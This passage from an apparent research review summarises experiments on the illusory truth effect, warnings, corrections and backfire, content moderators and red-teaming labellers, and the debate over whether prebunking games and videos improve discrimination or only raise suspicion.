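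The wording of a label seems to matter. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the label "disputed" by third-party fact-checkers had little impact, while the label "false" eliminated the effect. Five estimates are too few to show what makes a label useful. Labels can also affect unlabeled items. Brashier and colleagues cite a study in which tagging some fake stories as false made the untagged ones seem more accurate, presumably because readers assumed someone had checked them.

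Source cues vary in the same way. In Bell and colleagues' reading experiment, claims labelled as advertising did not end up significantly less believable than claims labelled as scientific studies or claims with no source. An advertisement may well be true, so the label gives readers little reason to reject any particular claim. The rule that everything in one voice is false gives them a reason to reject every statement in that voice. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, cited by Bell and colleagues, participants learned that every statement on the first list was false, and they then took familiarity as a sign of falsehood.

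Clear cues about whether each item is true can raise belief in the true items and lower belief in the false ones, so people get better at telling apart the items they have already seen. But they may only be remembering the answers, which would not help them judge new false claims, such as an invented cure.

### Warnings before and after reading

People who get a general warning learn that some of the material is false, but not which parts. Most experiments on repetition include such a warning in their instructions, often routinely. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, suspected that these warnings had made the effect of repetition look smaller than it is in everyday life, where false claims seldom come with one.

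In the first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims, such as "Biking is the first event in a triathlon" (swimming is first). Half the students first read that half the claims were true and half were false. Three to six days later, everyone judged the old claims and 36 new ones. Two further experiments, with 282 and 404 online workers, shortened the delay to 20 minutes and added a warning just before the test.

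| Warning | New claims rated true | Old claims rated true | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 51% | 70% | 19 |
| Experiment 1: before reading | 51% | 60% | 9 |
| Experiment 2: none | 48% | 78% | 31 |
| Experiment 2: before the test only | 46% | 80% | 34 |
| Experiment 2: before reading and before the test | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Experiment 3: before the test only | 49% | 76% | 27 |
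| Experiment 3: before reading and before the test | 50% | 61% | 11 |

A one-sentence warning before people read the claims cut the illusory truth effect by more than half in every experiment. The same warning just before the test did not reduce it, perhaps because asking people to judge truth already implies that some claims are false. More elaborate late warnings may work slightly better. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe experiments by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which explaining the effect to participants and encouraging them to resist it reduced it modestly.

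Jalbert and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, and found that the early warning did not consistently improve it. The warning lowered belief in old true claims as much as in old false ones, offsetting part of the increase in belief that repetition had caused. People rated new claims much as before, so the warning did not make them suspicious of everything.

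These results conflict with the meta-analysis, in which warnings made no significant difference. The experiments are better evidence because Jalbert and colleagues assigned people to warnings at random and kept everything else the same. Ye and colleagues had to compare different studies, and for 162 of their 366 estimates they could not tell whether participants had received a warning before reading. Ye and colleagues also suggest that a warning adds little when people are already rating truth, which would lower its average effect. Jalbert and colleagues' participants only read the claims, so a warning could make more difference.

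Jalbert and colleagues argue that a one-sentence warning can matter days later because it suspends people's normal assumption that others are telling them the truth. A reader of the triathlon claim may then wonder whether the race starts with swimming, and recall that doubt when the claim reappears. The experiments fit this account but did not measure what readers were thinking.

### Whether understanding a claim means believing it

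The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that this initial acceptance is part of understanding a claim, not just a habit. On this view, which he took from Spinoza, rejecting the claim takes a further step that needs effort. He contrasted it with Descartes's view that a person first understands a claim and then accepts or rejects it. If Gilbert was right, anyone who gets distracted before rejecting a claim will go on believing it, even after being told that it is false.

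Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 with invented vocabulary. Participants read sentences such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and they had to press a button. The interruption made them more likely to remember false sentences as true, but not to remember true sentences as false. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone later had participants read crime reports in which the false statements appeared in red. Readers who had to search for digits at the same time recommended longer prison terms when the false statements made the crime sound worse. The false statements made little difference to readers who could give the report their full attention.

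Descartes's view can explain the same results if a "false" marker is harder to remember than a "true" one. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov pointed out in 2005 that learning a monishna is not a star tells a person almost nothing, so there is little to remember. Learning that someone does not own a television is more informative. When they used statements of that kind, interruption no longer made people remember false statements as true. Gilbert's result therefore seems to depend on his uninformative sentences.

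Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found in 2009 that people could also reject false claims while distracted if they knew a good deal about the subject. In further experiments, participants only had to say whether a word was spelled correctly, yet they were slower to answer "yes" when the word completed a sentence they knew to be false. This suggests that people can check a claim against firm knowledge while they are still reading it, without a separate, effortful step to reject it.

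The evidence better supports a weaker version of Gilbert's idea. Pantazi et al. describe people as "truth biased", meaning they tend to treat new information as true. In the experiments on repetition, knowledge, a warning or a question about accuracy sometimes overrides this tendency. Readers who see an unfamiliar claim without a warning have nothing to override it with, so they are the most vulnerable.

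### How protection fades

A person who rejects a claim has to remember both the claim and that it is false. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* describes a theory in which memory stores "Vaccine is dangerous" with a separate tag meaning "not". If the tag disappears before the claim does, the person finds the claim familiar but no longer remembers that it is false.

A small model shows how a label can help at first and then do harm. Let t be the chance that a person still remembers the label, L the drop in belief when they do, and f the rise in belief from familiarity when they don't. Compared with never having seen the claim, the average change in belief is:

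change = −t × L + (1 − t) × f

As an invented example, suppose remembering the label lowers a claim's rating by 1 point (L = 1). Shortly after reading, 60% of people remember the label and familiarity adds 0.4 points for the rest, so the average rating changes by −0.44. A week later, only 10% remember the label and familiarity adds 0.2 points for the rest, so the average change is +0.08. When familiarity adds 0.2 points, the average rating rises if fewer than about 17% of people remember the label.

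There is little evidence on how long the benefit of rating truth lasts. Ye and colleagues write that it seems to vanish after about two days, but Brashier and colleagues still found it at two days for facts that students knew. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect of repetition returned after a week, although people had rated truth at the start. These results may be compatible, because a student who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can reject the claim that it is the leopard without remembering the first rating, while someone who guessed about an obscure claim has to remember it.

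### Whether corrections spread the myths they repeat

The model also shows why fact-checkers worried about repeating a myth to refute it. If readers forget the refutation but remember the myth, a correction could leave them believing the myth more than if they had read nothing. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect.

Early results seemed to confirm the fear that labeling a claim false could backfire. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues reported in 2005 that repeatedly telling older adults a claim was false helped them remember it as false in the short term, but made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. In 2017, Pluviano and colleagues reported that presenting vaccine myths alongside the corresponding facts had backfired compared with a control condition. Advice to communicators at the time included avoiding any mention of the myth.

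Later attempts to produce the effect have mostly failed. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the vaccine study in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* and did not find the backfire. The hardest test is a correction that introduces people to a myth they have never heard, because all of the myth's familiarity then comes from the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) ran three such experiments in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, with 1,718 people in total, and measured beliefs after a week. Results varied somewhat between experiments, but overall, people who read the corrections held no stronger misconceptions than people who saw neither the myth nor the correction.

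Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, likewise found no backfire immediately or after a week. In a third experiment, they gave people reasons to distrust the correction and found some sign of backfire in written answers but not on the rating scales. This one mixed result is weak evidence that distrust may cause backfire, but the possibility deserves more study.

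These findings don't contradict the illusory truth effect. A good correction usually explains why the claim is wrong and what is true instead, so it gives the reader much more to remember than a bare "false" label does. In the model, that means a higher t, and possibly some protection that lasts after the reader forgets the exact correction. Evidence that full corrections are safe therefore doesn't show that bare labels are.

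The *Debunking Handbook*, a guide for communicators on the Skeptical Science website, now tells readers not to hold back a correction for fear that it will backfire. Current evidence supports this advice for myths already in circulation. The case for introducing a new myth in order to correct it is weaker, because the best result in Ecker and colleagues' experiments was that readers ended up no worse off than people who had never seen the myth.

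### What remains after a correction

Corrections rarely remove a false claim's influence completely. In a typical experiment, people read a report of a warehouse fire that mentions oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard. A later message says the cupboard was empty. Many readers still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke, even if they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

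Continued influence is the effect of a false story that remains after a correction, whereas backfire is an increase in belief caused by the correction. Telling them apart depends on the comparison group. Suppose that people who never saw the onion story rate its believability at 2.0, people who saw it rate it at 3.0, and people who saw it and then a correction rate it at 2.4. The correction lowered belief by 0.6 points, but the corrected group still scores 0.4 points above the group that never saw the story, which is continued influence. The correction would have backfired if the corrected group had scored above 3.0, or if a group that read only the correction had scored above 2.0.

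A dispute over how well corrections work depends on the same comparisons. In a 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science, Chan and Albarracin combined the benefit of corrections with the misinformation's remaining influence, which they counted as negative. The combined figure was 0.19 and did not differ significantly from zero. Butler and colleagues objected that this had led others to conclude that corrections don't work. In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the calculation as a measure of whether the correction outweighs the misinformation. They also report the benefit of corrections alone, which is 0.39 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50).

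Butler and colleagues are right about how to read the combined figure, because a correction that removed exactly half of a story's influence would score zero even though it had helped. The separate estimate is more informative, but it may be too high. Chan and Albarracin found signs that studies of ineffective corrections had not been published, and only 28% of the experiments they reviewed measured both the benefit and the remaining influence.

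Familiarity with the myth does not seem to be the main reason it continues to influence people after a correction, because repeating it in the correction, which should make it more familiar, can reduce its influence. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study that tracked readers' eye movements over fictional news reports, an explicit reminder of the original claim reduced its later influence and helped people remember the retraction. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* also reports benefits from such reminders. Seeing both versions together may help people notice the conflict and replace the old explanation with the new one.

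### Professional content moderators

Content moderators, who decide which posts break technology companies' rules, read false claims as part of their job. A report in *The Verge* quoted former moderators who said that the material had gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust or that the 9/11 attacks were terrorism. These anecdotes can't show that exposure caused the doubts. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested the idea with employees of TaskUs, a moderation contractor that also employed several of the researchers.

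Their first experiment took place during work shifts. The moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, had at least three months' experience. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of which were true. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of these headlines and 32 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. Of the 239 who started, 199 finished.

Repetition raised accuracy ratings by 0.10 points (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), about equally for true and false headlines. The moderators placed 45.3% of new headlines and 48.5% of repeated ones on the "accurate" half of the scale. This is an increase of 3.2 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 7.1%. True headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones, so the effect of one repetition was small compared with the moderators' existing ability to tell them apart.

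Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy on 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Half the participants rated the first 16 headlines for interest, as before, and the other half rated them for accuracy. A second workplace experiment used the same design with 239 moderators who had not taken part in the first. The table gives the results for false headlines in points on the six-point scale, with 95% intervals.

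| | Effect of repetition after interest ratings | Change when people rated accuracy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Public, India | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) |
| Public, Philippines | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.11) |
| Moderators | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18) | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |

Rating accuracy at the start removed the effect in all three groups, and in the Philippine sample it slightly reversed the effect, by 0.05 points. The evidence comes mostly from the public samples, since the interval for the moderators is wide. Another 50 moderators dropped out of the second workplace experiment, and the survey software did not record which condition they had been in. The result remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

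The main analysis of the remedy covered only false headlines, so it does not show that the moderators became better at telling true from false. An accuracy rating might also reduce belief in true headlines seen before, as Jalbert and colleagues' warning did. The test took place in the same session, so it is unknown whether the protection would last a week.

Moderation also differs from the experimental task of rating how interesting a headline is. Moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule, and those applying a misinformation policy may already be thinking about accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators whether a post is accurate, even when that is not their main task. Their experiments tested an accuracy rating for every headline, and did not test whether an occasional question protects people from the posts in between.

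### People who write and label red-teaming data

Workers who build red-teaming datasets do a job similar to moderators'. They write prompts meant to draw out false or harmful answers, read what the model produces, and record whether the answer breaks a policy or how harmful it is. The moderator experiments apply to them only by analogy, but these differences suggest some risk: the workers may be judging something other than truth, and the model's answer may be a fluent page of argument. Longer pieces of health misinformation persuaded people more than short statements did in Schmid and Bauer's meta-analysis.

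A policy label is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Most companies' rules prohibit accurate instructions for making a poison but may allow a wrong date for a battle. A worker who marks an answer as a violation has therefore not marked it as false, and may later remember only what it claimed.

The experiments suggest some inexpensive changes. A warning before each batch could say that many answers contain errors. The form could ask whether the main claim is true, separately from whether the answer breaks a rule, and include "don't know" as an option. For claims that workers can't check, which will be common in medicine or chemistry, the form could show the correct answer after they submit their rating. Feedback had the largest estimated effects among the false cues, though from only nine experimental results. Someone would also have to verify the answers first.

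Lin and colleagues also warn that moderators who come to believe false claims they have seen many times may stop flagging them, and that programs that learn from their decisions will then learn the same mistakes. A company could check for this by asking its labellers, some weeks after a project, to rate a mixture of true and false claims, half of them from the project and half new. Labellers who had not worked on the project would need to rate the same claims for comparison.

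## Prebunking and the dispute over what it teaches

Prebunking reaches people before they read a false claim, whereas corrections and labels reach them while they are reading it or afterwards. For example, someone who expects false posts about onions and flu to spread this winter can tell people now what the posts will claim and why it is wrong.

Most prebunking follows inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that people exposed to weakened arguments against one of their beliefs would later resist stronger ones, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body to fight off the real one.

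According to the APA statement, a psychological inoculation has two parts. The first is a forewarning that somebody may try to mislead people, and the sense of threat should motivate them to defend their beliefs. The second is a weak version of the misleading message with a refutation, which gives them counterarguments. Without the warning and the refutation, people would just be exposed to a false claim, as Ben was.

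Some prebunks, called issue-based, deal with a single claim. An issue-based prebunk of the onion story would repeat the story and explain that no such study exists. It would protect people only against that story, and its author has to guess which falsehoods will spread. Like a correction, it may also introduce people to a myth they would otherwise never have heard.

A technique-based prebunk would warn people about any health claim that cites unnamed experts. One lesson could cover thousands of stories, and its examples can be invented and silly, so viewers are unlikely to believe them. But honest sources sometimes use the same techniques, so people who learn to distrust a technique may also distrust true stories.

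Prebunks also differ in how much people have to do. Reading a text or watching a video is passive inoculation. In active inoculation, people come up with arguments themselves, often by playing a game.

### The Bad News game

In Bad News, the player runs a fake news operation and chooses which invented stories and Twitter-like posts to publish. Two meters show how many followers the operation has and how credible it looks. If credibility falls to zero, the player loses. To win, the player must earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people through fake accounts, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. A related game, Go Viral!, takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19.

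The idea behind the game is that people who have used a trick themselves will recognise it when someone tries it on them. But players get little practice in recognising true news.

In the first evaluation, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden in 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same five posts before and after playing Bad News. Ratings of the three false posts fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones fell by no more than 0.04. The study had no control group, so Basol and colleagues ran one with a control group in 2020, in which 198 people played either Bad News or Tetris. Ratings of 18 false posts fell more after Bad News. Participants also rated three true posts, but the published paper did not report those results.

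Ratings of true posts sometimes fell. Maertens et al. (2020) found that the average rating of real news among 58 players dropped from 5.71 to 5.30 on a seven-point scale. They attributed the drop to having too few real items to measure reliably, and pointed to a related study in which ratings of real news rose. The small number of items is a fair objection, but it applies equally to studies in which ratings of true news held steady.

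### Prebunking videos

A short video can run as an advertisement, so it can reach people who would not choose to play a game. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. The videos warn viewers, explain the technique and illustrate it with harmless jokes, including a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

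In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version of similar length and content, and participants saw one of the two, chosen at random. The table shows how much each video widened the gap between ratings of the two versions, in standard deviations.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
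|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The effects shrink from left to right. The videos teach viewers to recognise a technique, and someone can notice that a post is emotional and still trust it. When the researchers repeated the emotional-language experiment a year later with 1,068 people, they found somewhat larger effects on all three measures.

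They then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which about 967,000 people watched. Within 24 hours, some viewers saw a headline and had to choose which technique it used, if any. One headline presented better education and action against street crime as the only two options, a false dichotomy. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

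Viewers were right more often, by at most about 4.5 percentage points. The standardised difference in proportions (h) was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The effect was larger for the video on false dichotomies (0.13) than for the one on emotional language (0.05). All six headlines in the test used one of the two techniques, so the test could not show whether viewers had also started to see manipulation in headlines that had none.

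Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, tested six more videos and found more mixed results. Their video on conspiracy theories follows McGuire's plan closely. It defines a conspiracy theory and warns viewers that somebody is targeting them. It then tells them that "they" have traced their online behaviour and manipulated them into watching, and explains how such talk creates the illusion of a secret plot.

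In the first of two experiments, 1,583 people in the United Kingdom watched one of three videos or a film about freezer burn. They rated how manipulative they found a set of posts, half of them neutral. The table compares each video with the freezer burn film, using only posts on that video's subject.

| Video | Rise in ratings of manipulative posts | Improvement in telling manipulative from neutral posts |
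|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Fake experts | 0.21 | 0.02 (not significant) |

All three videos made people more suspicious of manipulative posts, so measuring only that would have made all three look successful. But the fake experts video hardly improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. It also made neutral posts on the other two subjects seem more manipulative, by 0.28 and 0.22 standard deviations. The polarisation video did the same to neutral posts about conspiracies (0.21), but unlike the fake experts video, it improved judgements of posts about experts.

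The second experiment, with 1,603 people, tested videos on three faults in argument. Only the video on straw man arguments, which misstate an opponent's position to attack it, improved discernment. The video on "moving the goalposts", in which someone demands a new kind of evidence after losing the argument, seemed to make people distrust posts in general. So whether prebunking works depends a good deal on the video.

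### The re-analyses

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for game experiments in which people had rated both true and false items and the raw data were available. Five of the 41 candidate papers qualified. For each participant they calculated the area under the ROC curve and a bias score that runs from −1 (calls everything true) to +1 (calls everything false). These are the four experiments in which they compared a game group with a control group. In the last three, "after" is the average of all later tests.

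| Experiment | Group | People | Area, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basol, 2020 | Bad News | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | Control | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Maertens, experiment 1 | Bad News | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Control | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Maertens, experiment 2 | Bad News | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| | Control | 56 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |
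| Basol, 2021 | Go Viral! | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | Control | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Bias rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more in the game groups than in the control groups, while the area under the curve rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 more. An increase of 0.01 means that one more pair of headlines in a hundred is ranked correctly. In the Go Viral! experiment, the players and the control group both showed statistically significant improvement.

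Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games do not improve discrimination. Their evidence that the games increase suspicion is strong, but their evidence against any improvement in discrimination is weaker. The table rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one, because a small improvement could easily go undetected in groups this small, and all four comparisons slightly favour the game.

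Seeing false headlines twice did not make them more believable to the control group in Basol's 2020 experiment. These participants rated the same false headlines before and after playing Tetris, and their belief in them fell slightly. The first rating asked how reliable each headline was, and a question of that kind often prevents repetition from increasing belief, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

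Two studies provided the strongest early evidence for better discrimination. In the first evaluation, in 2019, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91. That rise may reflect suspicion alone, because the true headlines, about Brexit and President Trump's plan for a border wall, were well known and already averaged 6.10 out of 7 before the game. The Indian experiment by Iyengar, Gupta and Priya found an improvement of d = 0.45.

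When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that experiment with the sets counterbalanced, the average area fell from 0.73 to 0.72, a tiny change (d<sub>z</sub> = 0.04) that was far from significant. With 150 participants, the 95% interval on the same scale runs from a fall of about 0.20 to a rise of about 0.12. An effect of 0.45 is therefore very unlikely for these participants and headlines, but a small benefit remains possible. Suspicion did not rise significantly, so this experiment is poor evidence that the game causes distrust.

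Other teams have had mixed results. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Graham and colleagues in which 353 Canadian undergraduates became more suspicious after Bad News but no better at telling true from false. They also list a study of 516 Swedish school students by Axelsson and colleagues, in which the area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues call this rise negligible because the reported effect size is 0.06. That figure looks too low, since a slightly smaller rise in the 2019 evaluation gave 0.17. Better reasons for caution are that the Swedish study had no control group and used the same items twice.

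Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using much more data. They re-analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without increasing response bias.

A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reports nearly the reverse. Inoculation made people stricter about calling news true but did not improve their ability to tell true news from false. The preprint is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no experiment has tested directly against each other. It uses individual answers from 30,530 people in 30 experiments. The experiments also covered media literacy training, accuracy prompts and several other measures, so the evidence on inoculation comes from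 only some of these people.

### Why the analyses disagree

The choice of studies explains part of the disagreement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched in March 2022 and included only games, while Simchon and colleagues included videos as well. If videos teach discrimination better than games, adding them would raise the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because Simchon and colleagues found the improvement for games too.

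Stafford raises a different concern, that the 33 experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments from the same group does not remove it. Members of that group also ran the five sets of studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed, so any such flaw probably affects both analyses. Experiments by other teams, such as those by Graham and Seabrooke, are therefore valuable even though they are much smaller.

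An earlier meta-analysis shows how much results can depend on what is included. Lu and colleagues reported in 2023 that inoculation improves discernment, and the APA statement included this finding. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about the meta-analysis's methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In a notice titled *Correction*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) clarified that they had accepted studies without full randomisation. They had also treated any score that mixed true and false items as a measure of belief in misinformation. Such a score could improve because people recognised more true items, so their estimate for misinformation partly measures recognition of true items.

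Seabrooke and colleagues compared the studies that appear in both Lu's analysis and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's. For those studies, Lu and colleagues had also found mostly lower ratings of real news, so the two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 people, but its outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. Without ratings of true content, its results can't show whether prebunking improves discrimination or only increases suspicion, despite the large sample.

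#### Who wrote the headlines

In most of the game experiments, researchers wrote the false headlines and took the true ones from the news. One false headline said that the eighth season of *Game of Thrones* would be delayed by a salary dispute. A true one in the same experiment said that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Neither headline uses an obvious trick, so players can't use a lesson about manipulation to tell which is false. When a headline clearly uses one of the six techniques, players can apply the game's lesson directly and should do better than they would with ordinary news.

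The difficulty of the headlines also affects how much suspicion a study detects. In a 2020 experiment led by Roozenbeek, players of Bad News rated two sets of headlines. Before the game, true headlines averaged 4.50 and false ones 2.73 in Set A, compared with 5.08 and 2.60 in the easier Set B. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's bias score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Set A but only from 0.14 to 0.17 for Set B. When people already have firm opinions about the headlines, the game can change them less. An analysis that included many easy headlines could therefore find little added suspicion, even if players had become more wary of news they were unsure about.

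#### The statistical model

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an area for each participant and then tested each experiment separately. Many participants had rated only two or three true headlines, so these scores were very noisy. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the individual effects and their average together. Such a model can detect a small, consistent improvement that no single experiment could establish, and it may well have detected the slight advantage that appears in all four controlled comparisons.

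*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the plan for another meta-analysis, sets out a model that measures both changes at once. The probability that a person calls a headline accurate is:

P("accurate") = Φ(b₀ + b₁V + b₂T + b₃VT)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. V is +½ for a true headline and −½ for a false one, and T is +½ for people who received the intervention and −½ for the control group. With this coding, b₃ is the change in d′ and −b₂ is the change in c.

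An intervention can make people both better at telling true headlines from false ones (a higher d′) and more suspicious of headlines in general (a higher c). Suppose it increases d′ from 1.2 to 1.4 and c from 0.1 to 0.3. The share of false headlines that people believe then falls from 24% to 16%, and the share of true ones falls from 69% to 66%. A researcher interested mainly in d′ could call the intervention a success, while one worried about trust in true news could point to the lower belief in true headlines.

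The analysis plan converts ratings into "accurate" or "not accurate" and drops any answer at the midpoint of the scale. If a reader's rating of a true headline fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale, the analysis would drop the new rating, although it reflects the kind of mild doubt at issue. Its model also allows for differences between people but not between headlines, so it may overstate how certain we can be about how people would judge other news.

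In Biddlestone and colleagues' first experiment, the choice of analysis changed the result. When they compared average scores for each subject, only the polarisation video improved discernment. When they modelled the individual ratings, all three videos improved it, though two of the effects were barely significant (p = 0.049 and p = 0.045).

Greater statistical power can explain why Simchon and colleagues found an improvement in discrimination that smaller analyses missed, but not why they found no added suspicion, since that effect was large enough to be clear in several small experiments. Differences in headlines or comparisons might account for this, but nobody has shown which.

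#### Truth or manipulation

Participants in the video experiments mainly judged whether a post was manipulative. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulative posts were not always false. A post can be manipulative and literally true. Biddlestone and colleagues give the example of a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". It encourages readers to think the vaccine caused the death, without saying so.

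They argue that such content matters more than outright falsehood because it is more common. They cite research estimating that misleading headlines of this kind reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged. On this view, someone who learns to distrust the headline about the doctor has learned something useful, even though they would lose a point for doubting a true story in a test of true against false news.

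Learning to spot manipulation techniques helps people judge truth only if false stories use them more often than true ones. If 40% of the 50 false stories and 10% of the 950 true ones in the earlier stream of 1,000 use emotional language, that makes 20 false stories and 95 true ones. A story that uses emotional language is then more likely to be false than one that doesn't, but 83% of the stories that use it are still true. A reader who rejects all of them avoids 20 false stories but also misses 95 true ones.

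These invented percentages illustrate a real problem. Polarisation is one of the techniques that Bad News teaches players to distrust, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research by Hart and colleagues that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in reputable newspapers. Seabrooke and colleagues add that people often tell true headlines from false ones better than chance while believing they are guessing. Explicit rules may not improve on that kind of knowledge, and practice with examples might help more.

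Even as tests of whether people can recognize manipulation, these experiments help participants considerably by asking them about it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that someone who can name a manipulation technique when asked may not notice it while scrolling.

The best-supported conclusion is that videos help people recognise the techniques they teach, though some videos work much better than others. The evidence that games or videos help people tell true news from false is weaker, and for games any benefit is probably small. Games also made people more suspicious in several experiments, and Simchon and colleagues' average is not enough to dismiss those results.

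### Scepticism after other interventions

Prebunking is one of several measures that can make people doubt true news. Hoes and colleagues found greater scepticism after fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. Stafford describes their study as independent evidence about inoculation, but it tested different interventions, so it better supports the view that general suspicion is a common side effect of teaching people about falsehood.

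Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. But a general warning that Jalbert and colleagues gave before people read trivia claims left ratings of new claims largely unchanged.

The network meta-analysis also found that people had a stricter criterion after media literacy training but did not discriminate better. Paying people improved their discrimination without changing their criterion. Payment doesn't teach people which headlines are false, so people with a reason to make the effort can apparently judge news better than they usually do.

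## How far prebunking transfers and how long it lasts

Outside an experiment, nobody pays people to judge the news carefully or asks them which trick a post uses. Suppose Dan watches a video about emotional manipulation on Monday and sees a frightening post about a vaccine on Friday. If a researcher asked him, he might well name the technique. For the video to help him in his own feed, he has to notice the technique unprompted, judge better whether the post is true, and act on that judgement, for example by not sharing it. He could fail at any of these steps. Roozenbeek, Remshard and Kyrychenko (2024), in *Beyond the headlines*, call success in the laboratory "efficacy" and real-world impact "effectiveness", and complain that researchers rarely discuss how one leads to the other.

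### Naming the technique when asked

Prebunking videos do this best, both in the laboratory and in the YouTube campaign, where viewers improved by at most about 4.5 percentage points. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on Instagram. In that study, 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 were shown a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, some users saw a poll asking whether a single headline used fearmongering (the correct answer) or a false dilemma. Of the 403 respondents who had watched at least half the advertisement, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of 403 controls. Five months later, 66.4% of 244 viewers and 44.0% of 432 controls answered correctly.

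Some of this gap may come from how the researchers formed the groups. Users born in April, July or October served as controls, which is close to random assignment. But only about 12% of the users who received the advertisement watched enough of it to enter the treatment group. People willing to watch a lesson on manipulation probably differ from people who swipe past it, and the control group included both. Such a difference would also persist, which could explain why the gap did not shrink in five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest instead that the gap lasted because a lesson on one technique is easy to remember.

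The poll was also a weak test. Viewers had seen an example of fearmongering but none of a false dilemma, so they may have picked the answer that looked familiar. Like the YouTube test, it had no neutral headline to show whether users had started to see manipulation everywhere.

### Noticing it without being asked

Wang and colleagues tested whether people would apply the lesson unprompted on Yourfeed, a research website that imitates a social media feed. They told participants to browse, like and share posts as they normally would. Partway through the feed, an unskippable video of about 90 seconds appeared. Half the participants saw the emotional-language video that had worked in earlier experiments, and the rest saw one about bananas, freezer burn or curling. The site recorded how long each post stayed on the screen and whether the participant liked or shared it.

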